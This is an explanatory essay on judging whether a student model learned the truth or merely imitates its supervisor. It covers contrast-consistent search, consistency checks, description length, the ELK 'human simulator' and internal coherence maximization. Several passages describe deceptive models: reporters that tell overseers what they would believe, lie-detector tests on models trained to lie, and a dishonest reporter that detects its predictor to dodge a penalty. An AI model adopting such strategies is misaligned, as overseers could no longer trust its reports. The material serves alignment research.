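Because *k* cannot exceed *e* or *m*, the error rate is at least |*e* − *m*|. It is at most *e* + *m*, or 2 − *e* − *m* if *e* + *m* is more than 1. For both T and R, *e* and *m* are 20%, so each student's error rate is between 0% and 40%. T and R are at opposite ends of this range.

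When *m* is more than twice *e*, these limits show that the student is worse than its supervisor. For example, a student that disagrees with this supervisor on half the questions must be wrong on at least 30% of all questions. But as long as the supervisor is right at least half the time, no disagreement rate can show that a student is better, because the upper limit is never below *e*.

*Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues, 2023) computes limits of this kind for any number of possible answers and for several measures besides accuracy. In many of the paper's tests, the limits were narrow enough to help choose between models. The method needs an estimate of how often each weak label occurs with each correct answer, which, without ground truth, requires assumptions about the supervisors' errors.

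### The problem of induction

If observations could never favor one world over another that fits them equally well, it seems nobody could learn from experience. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem by defining "grue" to mean green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Before that date, all evidence that emeralds are green is equally good evidence that they are grue.

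*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes this point by counting the answer keys that fit the training data. If 16 questions remain unseen and each has 19 possible answers, there are 19¹⁶ such keys, about 288 quintillion. For each unseen question, exactly one in 19 of these keys gives any particular answer. Unless some keys are more plausible than others, the training data gives no reason to prefer one answer to an unseen question over another.

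Learning works in practice because people and learning algorithms favor some possibilities over others, and the ones they favor are often right. A developer may likewise make an assumption that favors T over R. This is consistent with the argument, so the argument does not refute induction.

Learning from weak labels is still harder than ordinary learning. Ordinary labels are examples of the truth, so a model that fits them will also be right about new cases if those resemble the old ones. Weak labels are examples of the supervisor's answers, so under the same assumption a model that fits them will naturally predict what the supervisor would say about new cases, as student S does. Learning the truth from weak labels requires a further assumption that specifies how the truth differs from the labels.

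Mistaken assumptions are also harder to discover. A forecaster who expects tomorrow to be like today can check the next day, and in Goodman's riddle, looking at a new emerald after the date shows which hypothesis was right. But more weak labels won't show a developer that choosing R was a mistake. If a program that R approved later crashes, the developer does learn something, but only because the crash is a piece of ground truth.

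### Worst cases and typical cases

An argument from possible worlds shows that a criterion can fail, but not how often it will. A theorem by Friedl and colleagues has the same limit. It shows that if an evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor any of the models that do equally well in training may produce one that imitates the evaluator. The theorem does not rule out that this almost never happens.

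*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay from an online forum, distinguishes an AI system that is looking for harmful actions its overseers will miss from the training process that produces models. The overseers have to assume that such a system will find any gap they leave. The training process does not search for such gaps, so if only a few of the models it could produce are dangerous, the risk depends on how common those models are.

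In the example with 1,000 questions, R is unusual because all 200 of its disagreements with the supervisor are mistakes. A student that disagreed on 200 questions at random would be expected to correct 40 of the supervisor's errors and get 680 questions right. To be more accurate than the supervisor, a student must correct more errors than it introduces. The students in Goel and colleagues' experiments did this on average, since they were more accurate than their supervisors.

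Garg and colleagues' practical method also works far better than a worst-case analysis would suggest. On labeled source data, it finds the confidence threshold at which the share of answers above it equals the classifier's accuracy. It then estimates accuracy on the target data as the share of answers there that exceed the same threshold. On a range of image and language datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Their impossibility result implies that the method must fail for some kinds of change in the data, and they found one in a simplified setting, where narrowing the range of the inputs made the method overestimate accuracy.

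Comparing students by their worst-case error would also be of little use in choosing one. S is wrong on exactly 20% of the questions, while T and R could each be wrong on up to 40%, so a developer who wanted the lowest worst-case error would choose S, the imitator. To have a chance of getting a student like T, the developer has to accept some risk of getting one like R. The same standard would favor a copy over any student that disagrees with the supervisor, as long as the supervisor is right at least half the time and the developer knows only its error rate.

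But any claim about typical worlds assumes which worlds to count and how much weight to give each. One of the "no free lunch" theorems shows that if every possible assignment of answers to yes/no questions counts equally, every learning method is wrong half the time on average on questions it has not seen. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) contrasts this result with "induction-friendly" settings, where assumptions narrow down the possible worlds. Experiments on tasks with known answers are evidence about which worlds are common. That evidence may not apply to tasks nobody can check, because those tasks may differ systematically from the ones people can check, just as the clinic's winter cases may differ from its summer ones.

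Selection can also make a rare case likely. If only one in 1,000 candidate students resembles R, but it scores highest on the developer's criterion, the developer will always choose it. The same danger arises if a student has learned to produce whatever the criterion rewards. The essay on worst-case thinking recommends assuming the worst in that situation.

### The assumption behind each criterion

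A label-free criterion can work well even if it would fail in some worlds that fit the observations. When it works, it relies on some fact about the world that the observations do not establish. For example, choosing the student that best matches held-out weak labels makes sense if the supervisor's mistakes are random, but not if students can learn to reproduce them.

Knowing what form the truth takes can help a great deal. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) considers an evaluator whose test questions and correct answers may have been in a model's training data. A model that had memorized the test would get a perfect score but might fail on everything else. An evaluator who sees only the model's test answers can evaluate it accurately only when a small number of questions make up most of what the model will face in use.

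Talwar shows that for some families of functions, asking the model new questions without known answers makes up for this. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule, so that the answer for *x* + *r* is the sum of the answers for *x* and *r*. The evaluator can check the model's answer for *x* by choosing a random *r* and subtracting the model's answer for *r* from its answer for *x* + *r*. A model that doubled every correct answer would also pass this check, so the evaluator still needs a correct answer to identify the true linear rule. If the truth is not linear, a model can pass the check and be wrong almost everywhere.

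## Consistency as a sign of truth

True answers are consistent with each other. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and a number divisible by 7 and 13 cannot be prime. Wrong answers may break such rules, and a developer can notice this without knowing the correct answers. Consistency could therefore help to pick out a truth-tracking student, but only if few other things a model might learn are equally consistent.

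### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built a method on these two assumptions, a year before Burns led the weak-to-strong experiments at OpenAI. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), ignores what a model writes, because a model trained on human text may repeat human mistakes. It looks for the truth in the model's activations instead:

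1. Turn each yes/no question into a *contrast pair* of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both statements through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements. This is meant to remove the obvious difference between them, which is the last word.
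4. Train a *probe*, a simple formula that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1. This number stands for the probability that the statement is true.
5. Answer each question with the average of two estimates: the probability of the "Yes" statement, and one minus the probability of the "No" statement.

Training adjusts the probe to make a *loss*, or penalty, as small as possible. If the probe gives the two statements the probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, the loss for that question is

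$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

Neither term of the loss uses the correct answer. The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term measures confidence and is small only if one of the probabilities is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

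Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. Its average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' direct answers without examples (*zero-shot*). These averages exclude one model, whose training data included most of the datasets. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. The team also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real ones. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%.

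CCS sorts statements into two groups without determining which group is the true one. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever labeling gave the higher accuracy, so they needed ground truth for this last step, and no probe could score below 50%. This is the problem of the flipped world, in which true and false change places. Negation can't identify the true group because it treats true and false alike, but Burns and colleagues point out that "and" could in principle. Joining a statement from each group with "and" must produce a false statement, so the group it falls into is the false one.

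### Two theorems about the loss

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that the CCS loss cannot single out the truth. Their first theorem concerns any rule *h* that assigns 1 (yes) or 0 (no) to every question. The rule could give the correct answer or the supervisor's answer, or it could say whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe output

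$$p^+ = h, \qquad p^- = 1 - h$$

The consistency term is then [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]², which is zero. Either *h* or 1 − *h* is always 0, so the confidence term is zero as well. The loss can't be negative, so this probe is optimal, and its answer to each question is *h*. The three students in the example with 1,000 questions, T, S and R, each correspond to a probe with zero loss.

Real probes get close to 0 and 1 but never reach them, and the second theorem covers this case. It starts with any probe and any set of yes/no answers that one would like it to give. Wherever the probe already gives the desired answer, leave it alone. Wherever it does not, replace *p*⁺ with 1 − *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with 1 − *p*⁻. This reverses the probe's answer, unless the average in step 5 was exactly one half. The loss stays the same, for two reasons:

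- The consistency term is the square of *p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1. The replacement changes only the sign of this quantity, and squaring removes the sign.
- For the confidence term, Farquhar and colleagues use the square of the smallest of *p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. The replacement puts these four numbers in a different order, so the smallest is still the same.

For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the loss is 0.02 before and after. The original confidence term uses only *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, so it arbitrarily favors low outputs. With that term, the loss would fall from 0.05 to 0.02.

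The theorems prove that these probes exist, but not that training will find them. A probe that can only add up weighted activations may also be unable to express some of the rules. The probe that training finds depends on what is prominent in the activations and on details such as the wording of the prompt. That probe could track the truth, but the loss gives no reason to expect it to.

### What the probes found

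Farquhar and colleagues then tested which features the probes pick up in practice. For each experiment, they trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting points, mostly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. For comparison, they used two standard methods that don't use consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which activations vary most, and *k*-means sorts them into clusters.

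In the first experiment, the probes were supposed to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. The team added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). PCA and *k*-means had learned to tell the two words apart, and so had many of the CCS probes, some perfectly.

In the second experiment, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the actual sentiment poorly. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not have represented an opinion. The probes could instead have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's view matched the one at the end of the prompt.

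The third experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the text to be classified. The task was to choose the topic of a short text from two options. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies, though they did well on other topics. These probes differed from the accurate ones only in their random starting points. PCA and *k*-means mostly stayed accurate.

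The effects were weaker on a version of another model, T5, that was further trained to follow instructions. Alice had to repeat her stated opinion several times before the probes clearly followed it, and her implied opinion did not noticeably reduce their accuracy. Probes therefore do not always follow a distracting feature, but the loss does not show when they do.

Even the original success of CCS may owe little to consistency. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Both methods use contrast pairs, which may account for most of their success by making the difference between true and false statements prominent.

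In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained CCS probes on LLaMA 30b, using simple factual sentences and their negations. The probes achieved a very low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. Most had learned which sentences contained a negation, even though nobody had planted this as a distraction and a step in the method should have hidden it. At one layer of the network, the average output was 0.990 for sentences without a negation and 0.012 for sentences with one.

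Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a better way to hide the negations would not solve the underlying problem. The probabilities of any statement and its negation add up to 1. This includes "this sentence is true and commonly believed" and its negation, "this sentence is false or not commonly believed", so a probe that tracks these instead of truth alone is also perfectly consistent. Testing all the laws of probability would rule out some such alternatives, but far from all of them.

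Later work on lie detection gives similar reasons for caution about reading beliefs from activations. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and used the models' written reasoning to confirm their beliefs. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities had worked better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie, but they did much worse on these 13. A judge that read the written reasoning kept a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, partly because Cooney's method of confirming beliefs favored models whose reasoning revealed them. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

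### How many features resemble the truth

Burns had anticipated that a probe might find "what a human would say" instead of what the model believes. He replied that a model should have only a few such truth-like features. While reading a statement, a model might usefully represent whether it is true and whether people would think so. It would gain little from working out what Bill Gates would think, unless the text involved him. A developer could look for one consistent feature, then for another that gives different answers, and so on until they had found them all. Three yes/no facts would then be enough to pick the right one out of eight features, and ten would be enough for 1,024.

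Burns also suggested a way to choose from the list without labels. On questions too hard for people, the feature for human opinion should stay near 50%, since people do not know the answer, while the feature for the model's own belief should be close to 0% or 100%. This works if people know when they are unsure. An engineer who overlooks a subtle bug is confident that the program works, so a feature that represents the engineer's opinion will also give that a high probability. The method is therefore least useful for confident mistakes like this one, which matter most here.

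Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and which superstitions people hold, helps a model predict text on the internet. Each of these sets of beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to avoid distractions like "Banana", but not features that represent such beliefs, even if the methods test for more forms of consistency.

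The disagreement is partly about when a model represents these beliefs. Burns's argument concerns features that are active on almost any question, and a model might be able to represent a thousand points of view but use only two or three at a time. The experiments with Alice do not settle this, because every prompt that included her opinion also introduced her. The question matters less for a student trained on weak labels, because the supervisor's opinion helps it predict those labels. Even if the student used only a few points of view at a time, the supervisor's would probably be one of them.

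### When the supervisor is consistent

A developer could also choose the student whose answers contradict each other least. This will not reject an imitator if the supervisor's beliefs are coherent. Suppose the supervisor believes that 91 is prime and that neither 7 nor 13 divides it. A student that copies all three answers is wrong each time but never contradicts itself. To expose the mistake, the developer has to connect it to something the supervisor gets right, for example by asking for the product of 7 and 13.

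Consistency can even favor the imitator over a better student. Suppose the developer asks 500 yes/no questions and the negation of each, 1,000 questions in all. One student learned the truth but gets a random 5% of them wrong, so it sometimes contradicts itself. The other copies a supervisor who is wrong about 20% of the original questions and about the negations of those same questions, so its answers are fully consistent despite having more errors.

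| Student | Wrong answers | Pairs with contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-tracking, with random slips | 50 | about 48 |
| Imitates a consistent supervisor | 200 | 0 |

The first student contradicts itself whenever it gets exactly one question of a pair wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. The imitator makes four times as many mistakes but gets a perfect consistency score.

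An inconsistent supervisor is easier to distinguish from the truth than a consistent one. Suppose three raters label statements by majority vote. The first believes both *A* and *B*, the second only *A*, and the third only *B*. *A* and *B* each get two votes, but the statement "*A* and *B*" gets only one. A student that imitates the majority will therefore contradict itself, though a student that imitates any one rater will not. Whether consistency can reveal imitation depends on how the supervisor's mistakes are related to each other, which varies between supervisors.

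Some newer methods combine consistency with other criteria. Internal coherence maximization, for instance, also looks for answers that are easy to predict from one another.

### Witnesses who tell the same story

Philosophers have long debated whether coherence is a sign of truth. According to coherentism, a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a standard objection that, for any coherent system of beliefs, another equally coherent system may contradict it. The theorems of Farquhar and colleagues show the same for probes.

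In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis gave an example in which coherence seems to be powerful evidence. Several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. If their stories were false, they would be unlikely to agree by chance, because there are so many different false stories they could have told. Lewis concluded that their agreement can make the story highly probable.

Lewis thought that each report needed at least some credibility of its own. Another philosopher, Laurence BonJour, argued in 1985 that independence was enough. The encyclopedia sets out a proof that favors Lewis, under two conditions for two witnesses who both report *A*:

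- Each report alone leaves the probability of *A* unchanged.
- The reports are *conditionally independent*: once it is given whether *A* is true, one report does not affect the probability of the other.

The two reports together therefore also leave the probability of *A* unchanged. Agreement can add to the credibility that reports already have, but under these conditions it cannot make reports credible if they had no credibility individually. Some coherentists reject the conditions, and others reject the use of probability theory here.

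Even when each report is credible and the witnesses are independent, more coherence does not always mean a higher probability of truth. Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, proves this for a simple case:

- Two witnesses report the same statement *H*, whose probability beforehand, *h*, lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- Each witness is either completely reliable or completely unreliable. A reliable witness reports *H* if it is true and never if it is false. An unreliable witness reports *H* with probability *h*, whether or not it is true.
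- Each witness has the same probability *r* of being reliable. It is greater than zero and does not depend on whether *H* is true.
- The two reports are conditionally independent.

The probability of *H* after both reports is then

$$\frac{(h + r(1-h))^2}{h + r^2(1-h)}$$

If *h* is 1% and *r* is 20%, the first report raises the probability of *H* to about 21% and the second to about 87%, just as Lewis would expect. But the formula has a surprising property. A less likely story is a more remarkable thing for two unreliable witnesses to agree on, so their agreement is stronger evidence, but the story also has further to climb. The value of *r* determines which effect is greater:

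| Chance that each witness is reliable | Probability of *H* after both reports, if it was 10% before | The same, if it was 30% before |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.1% | 44.6% |
| 50% | 93.1% | 88.9% |

Olsson defines a measure of coherence as a number calculated only from the probabilities that the reported statements and their logical combinations had before anyone reported them. In this case the measure can depend only on *h*, so it ranks the two columns in the same order whatever the value of *r*. If it ranks the 10% story as more coherent, the ranking is wrong for the first row, and if it ranks the 30% story as more coherent, the ranking is wrong for the second. Olsson proves that no measure that gives different scores for at least two values of *h* can guarantee that more coherent reports are more likely to be true, even when *r* is held constant. The theorem doesn't apply to a measure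 that gives every case of complete agreement the same score, but such a measure can't be used to compare these cases.

Bovens and Hartmann published a different impossibility result in 2003. They compare sets of three reports with different contents, and they also assume the reports are independent and individually credible. They hold constant the witnesses' reliability and the prior probability that all three reports are true, whereas Olsson lets that probability vary. In their example, one set is more likely to be true when reliability is low and the other when it is high, so any ranking of the two by coherence is wrong at some level of reliability. Their main proof treats reliability as fixed, and they argue that the result extends to uncertain reliability.

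Olsson objects that a measure could avoid Bovens and Hartmann's counterexample by scoring the two sets as equally coherent. Olsson's definition allows this because it requires only that a more coherent set be more probable. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bovens and Hartmann require a set that is *at least as* coherent to be at least as probable, which rules out a tie between sets with different probabilities.

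Coherence can still be useful evidence despite both results. The encyclopedia cites computer simulations in which, for almost all of the established measures of coherence, the more coherent of two sets was usually also the more probable. But the conditions are hard to meet when choosing a student. One student's answers to related questions all come from the same model, so they are not independent reports, and a shared mistake can make them agree. The developer also needs some reason, other than consistency, to think the answers are credible in the first place.

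### Catching mistakes without an answer key

Inconsistency is much stronger evidence of error than consistency is of truth. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) use inconsistency to find mistakes by models whose answers people cannot grade. Each check relies on a rule about how the true answers to related questions must be related, so nobody has to know the answers to apply it. If a model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, although the check does not reveal which.

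Chess is a good test because programs play far better than people, but the rules imply many simple relationships between the correct ratings of positions. For instance, if a position has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating the board makes no difference to who should win. Fluri and colleagues ran such checks on Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In 0.6% of 200,000 random positions of this kind, turning or mirroring the board changed the rating by more than 0.25. In another position, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then lowered the chance to 0% after that move was played.

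These failures became less common only slowly as the program got stronger. When it examined eight times as many positions before giving a rating, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A search designed to find inconsistencies found up to nine times more of them than random sampling. A student that passes a random set of checks may therefore fail carefully chosen ones.

Fluri and colleagues also asked language models to forecast future events. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but GPT-4's forecasts missed this by more than 0.2 for 10.9% of questions. Instructing the model to consider the opposite question too reduced this to 2.9%. However, the share of questions for which rewording changed the forecast by more than 0.2 rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of *A* given *B* to that of *B* given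 *A*, did not decrease. Training or selecting students for one kind of consistency may therefore not improve other kinds.

Passing a consistency check shows very little about whether a model has learned the truth. A forecaster that gives every event a probability of 50% is consistent on opposites and reworded questions and obeys Bayes' rule, but its forecasts contain no information about the future. Fluri and colleagues warn that passing simple checks would not justify complete trust in better models either.

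If no question belongs to more than one check, the number of failed checks is a lower limit on the number of mistakes, because each failed check contains at least one wrong answer. The student with random slips has about 48 contradictory pairs, so it made at least that many mistakes, close to the true total of 50. The imitator has no contradictory pairs, so its lower limit is zero, although 200 of its answers are wrong.

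## Simplicity as a sign of truth

A student that imitates a consistent supervisor passes every consistency check, but it may need a more complicated rule than a student that learned the truth. The imitator has to know both the subject and how the supervisor gets it wrong, whereas answering correctly requires knowing only the subject. Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations, would then favor the student that learned the truth. This assumes that the rule for the correct answers is shorter, or takes less computation, than the rule for the supervisor's answers.

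### Measuring simplicity in bits

The *description length* of a set of labels is the number of bits in the shortest message that would let someone who already has the questions reconstruct the labels. Such a message can state a rule and then list the exceptions. Under the principle of minimum description length, the best rule is the one that makes the whole message, including the exceptions, shortest.

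Suppose a supervisor gets 200 of 1,000 yes/no questions wrong, and the message states the rule for the correct answers. An efficient code spends −log₂ *p* bits on something that happens with probability *p*. Marking a label as correct therefore costs about 0.322 bits, and marking it as wrong costs about 2.322:

$$800 \times 0.322 + 200 \times 2.322 \approx 722$$

Encoding the labels as "truth plus random slips" thus takes the length of the truth rule plus about 722 bits. Sending the labels without any rule would take 1,000 bits. If all the supervisor's errors are learnable, the message can instead describe the supervisor. This description reproduces every label, so there are no exceptions to list.

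The cost of the exceptions grows with the number of labels, while the description of the supervisor stays the same length. If the truth rule takes 200 bits and the description of the supervisor takes 5,200, the totals are:

| Number of labels | Truth plus random slips | Description of the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 922 bits | 5,200 bits |
| 10,000 | 7,419 bits | 5,200 bits |
| 100,000 | 72,393 bits | 5,200 bits |

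Imitation becomes a shorter explanation than the truth after about 6,900 labels. A supervisor who is wrong only 1% of the time delays this to about 62,000 labels. If three quarters of the errors are learnable and the rest are random, it happens after about 11,500. The truth remains the simpler explanation for any number of labels only if all the errors are random, because a description of the supervisor then has to list the same exceptions.

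Simplicity is more useful for telling student T from student R. Both disagree with the supervisor on 200 questions, so encoding the exceptions takes 722 bits for either student, and the shorter rule gives the shorter total description. If R's additional mistakes, beyond the supervisor's, follow no pattern, its rule has to list them, which makes it longer.

What a student learned in pretraining also affects these lengths. If it learned a lot about programming, it needs only a few bits to point to that knowledge. But pretraining also taught it a lot about what people believe. Christiano and colleagues expect that a model trained to answer questions could reuse an existing model of human behavior instead of building one from scratch. If pointing to the supervisor's opinion took only ten bits more than pointing to the truth, 14 labels would be enough to make imitation the shorter explanation.

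### Penalties on the human simulator

Developers normally favor simpler models by adding a penalty to the training objective, for instance on large weights, rather than by calculating description lengths. In the vault example, the direct translator and the human simulator fit error-free training answers equally well, so training selects the reporter with the lower penalty. Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would select the direct translator. For each penalty, they tried to describe a situation in which it would select the wrong reporter.

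"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first considers a penalty on complexity, which could favor the direct translator. The human simulator has to contain a person's model of the world and a method of drawing conclusions from it, while the direct translator needs only a mapping from each human concept to something in the predictor. But the size of that mapping depends on the predictor, whereas the human simulator stays the same size however complicated the predictor becomes. If the predictor represents a room as atoms or physical fields, for example, the direct translator may need a long calculation to work out how many people are in the room.

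Their worked example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on their neighbors. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of a few kinds of object, such as one that moves diagonally. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object. As objects get larger, these patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells, while people's rules for how objects behave grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is the simpler reporter.

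A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The human simulator has to reason through a human's entire model of the world to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. However, the lookup is also slow if the predictor has ten trillion variables and the answer depends on many of them, and the human simulator may be fast if the training questions are easy. Harder questions don't necessarily help, because some, such as what an encrypted message says, would be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a cleverly chosen set of questions would give the direct translator a lasting speed advantage.

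The third penalty is on using results that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the video last. If a robber takes the diamond, the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator needs the predicted video. The penalty should therefore favor the direct translator.

In the counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only then decides whether to steal it. After the tampering, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may or may not steal it. A reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It would use fewer late results than an honest reporter, but would be wrong if the robber steals the diamond.

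Several of the 197 proposals in a prize competition for better ideas suggested identifying the human simulator by what it must contain. They would penalize a reporter if a second model could easily learn to predict human behavior from the reporter's activations. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* responds with an *obfuscated* human simulator, whose inner workings are too scrambled to adapt to another task. Scrambling makes the reporter longer and slower, but if simulating a person takes a much shorter and faster program than translating, the scrambled simulator is still shorter and faster than the direct translator.

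Other entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state as far as possible while keeping enough to answer people's questions. They hoped this would discard the details needed to work out what a person would believe. But the human simulator could produce the shortest such summary by working out which situations a person would consider possible, and how likely, and encoding only those. The summary would then copy the person's errors. Alignment Research Center notes that this might take too much computation, and expects that in practice the best compression would translate the predictor's state in some places and imitate a person in others.

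### Why the right reporter depends on the predictor

All of these penalties compare reporters, but whether a reporter is honest also depends on the predictor it is attached to. Suppose a certain number in one predictor represents whether the diamond is in the vault, while the number in the same place in another predictor represents whether the diamond will appear on camera. The two numbers agree in every training situation because any tampering in those situations shows up on camera. A reporter that just reads out this number is a direct translator for the first predictor and behaves like a human simulator for the second.

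The reporter has the same length and speed in both cases, and it gives the same answers in training. A penalty based only on the reporter and its training answers is therefore the same in both cases, which must be wrong for one of them. A better criterion has to take into account how the predictor uses the number, for example whether the predicted path of a fleeing robber depends on it.

Christiano and colleagues tried to exploit this dependence. A direct translator is specific to its predictor and produces gibberish with most others. The human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents these in the same way. They therefore considered penalizing reporters that work with many predictors. A dishonest reporter can avoid the penalty by first checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and answering nonsense if it is not. It has to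 memorize the predictor to do this, which takes little space if the predictor has a short description. A physics simulation can have a short description even if it contains a vast number of atoms, because they all obey the same few laws.

### Internal coherence maximization

Another approach sets the supervisor aside and looks for a simple pattern in the student's own knowledge. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. The score of a set of labels is

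$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labeled questions}) - (\text{number of contradictions})$$

where *xᵢ* is a question, *yᵢ* is its label, *P* is the probability according to the pretrained model, and *α* sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is *mutual predictability*. It is high when the labels seem to follow a single concept that the model understands. Labeling everything "true" is also very predictable, so the second part subtracts points for contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to the same math problem.

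Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few questions, typically eight.
2. Pick a question and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the others.
3. Repair any contradictions this causes, changing older labels if that gives a better score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.
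5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then finetune the model on the finished labels.

The results were close to those of training on the correct answers. Wen and colleagues used Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters for the math task and 70 billion for the others, and compared ICM with contrast-consistent search (CCS):

| Task | Trained on correct labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
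| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

People averaged about 60% on the blog posts, so ICM brought out an ability that human labels would have obscured. When judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, ICM reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on ordinary human labels. Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average it matched one trained on Anthropic's own human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding.

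The result on misconceptions is the most relevant, because a model that just repeated popular opinion would do badly on such questions. But it is only partial evidence that ICM finds the truth where people are wrong. Many writers have corrected these misconceptions, so a pretrained model can learn the correct answers from text.

ICM's remaining mistakes were also not random. Wen and colleagues put labeled examples in the model's prompt, and the model did worse with labels that had randomly placed errors than with ICM's labels, though both sets were equally accurate. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding better. If so, ICM will confirm the model's mistakes.

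Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM should fail. In each pair of poems, the one that mentioned the sun counted as better, but the model was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, even though "prefer the poem with the sun" is a very short rule that would have made the labels easy to predict from one another. A short rule is therefore not enough, because the search also has to find it, starting from what the model already associates with good poems.

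A different concept can also take the place of the intended one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a less compute-intensive relative of ICM, in which a model repeatedly relabels questions using its own earlier answers as examples. The questions asked whether statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were factually correct. The labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Political leaning is also a coherent concept, and it makes labels predictable from one another.

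### Coherence as description length

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain why methods like ICM might work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its probability according to a model, with each answer conditioned on the ones before it:

$$\chi = \log_2 P(a_1) + \log_2 P(a_2 \mid a_1) + \log_2 P(a_3 \mid a_1, a_2) + \dots$$

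−*χ*, rounded up, is the number of bits an efficient code needs to write down all the answers. The most coherent answers therefore have the shortest description. ICM uses a close variant in which each answer depends on all the others, including later ones.

Their example is a model of sauce choices in which 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% never use mayonnaise. Half of them put mustard on burgers and, independently, half put ketchup on fries, while the others use something else. "Mayonnaise on both" has a probability of 0.3 and a description length of 1.74 bits. "Mustard on burgers, ketchup on fries" has a probability of 0.175 and a description length of 2.51 bits, so it is less coherent.

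But the more coherent pair of answers is less accurate on average. For a randomly chosen person, "mayonnaise" is right 30% of the time for each food, while "mustard" and "ketchup" are each right 35% of the time. Maximizing coherence gives the best chance that every answer is right, but it can lower the average number of right answers, even if the model's probabilities are perfect.

To prove a guarantee about accuracy, Qiu and colleagues add some questions with known answers. Their procedure chooses the set of answers with the highest accuracy on these questions after subtracting a penalty:

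$$\sqrt{\frac{2L + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

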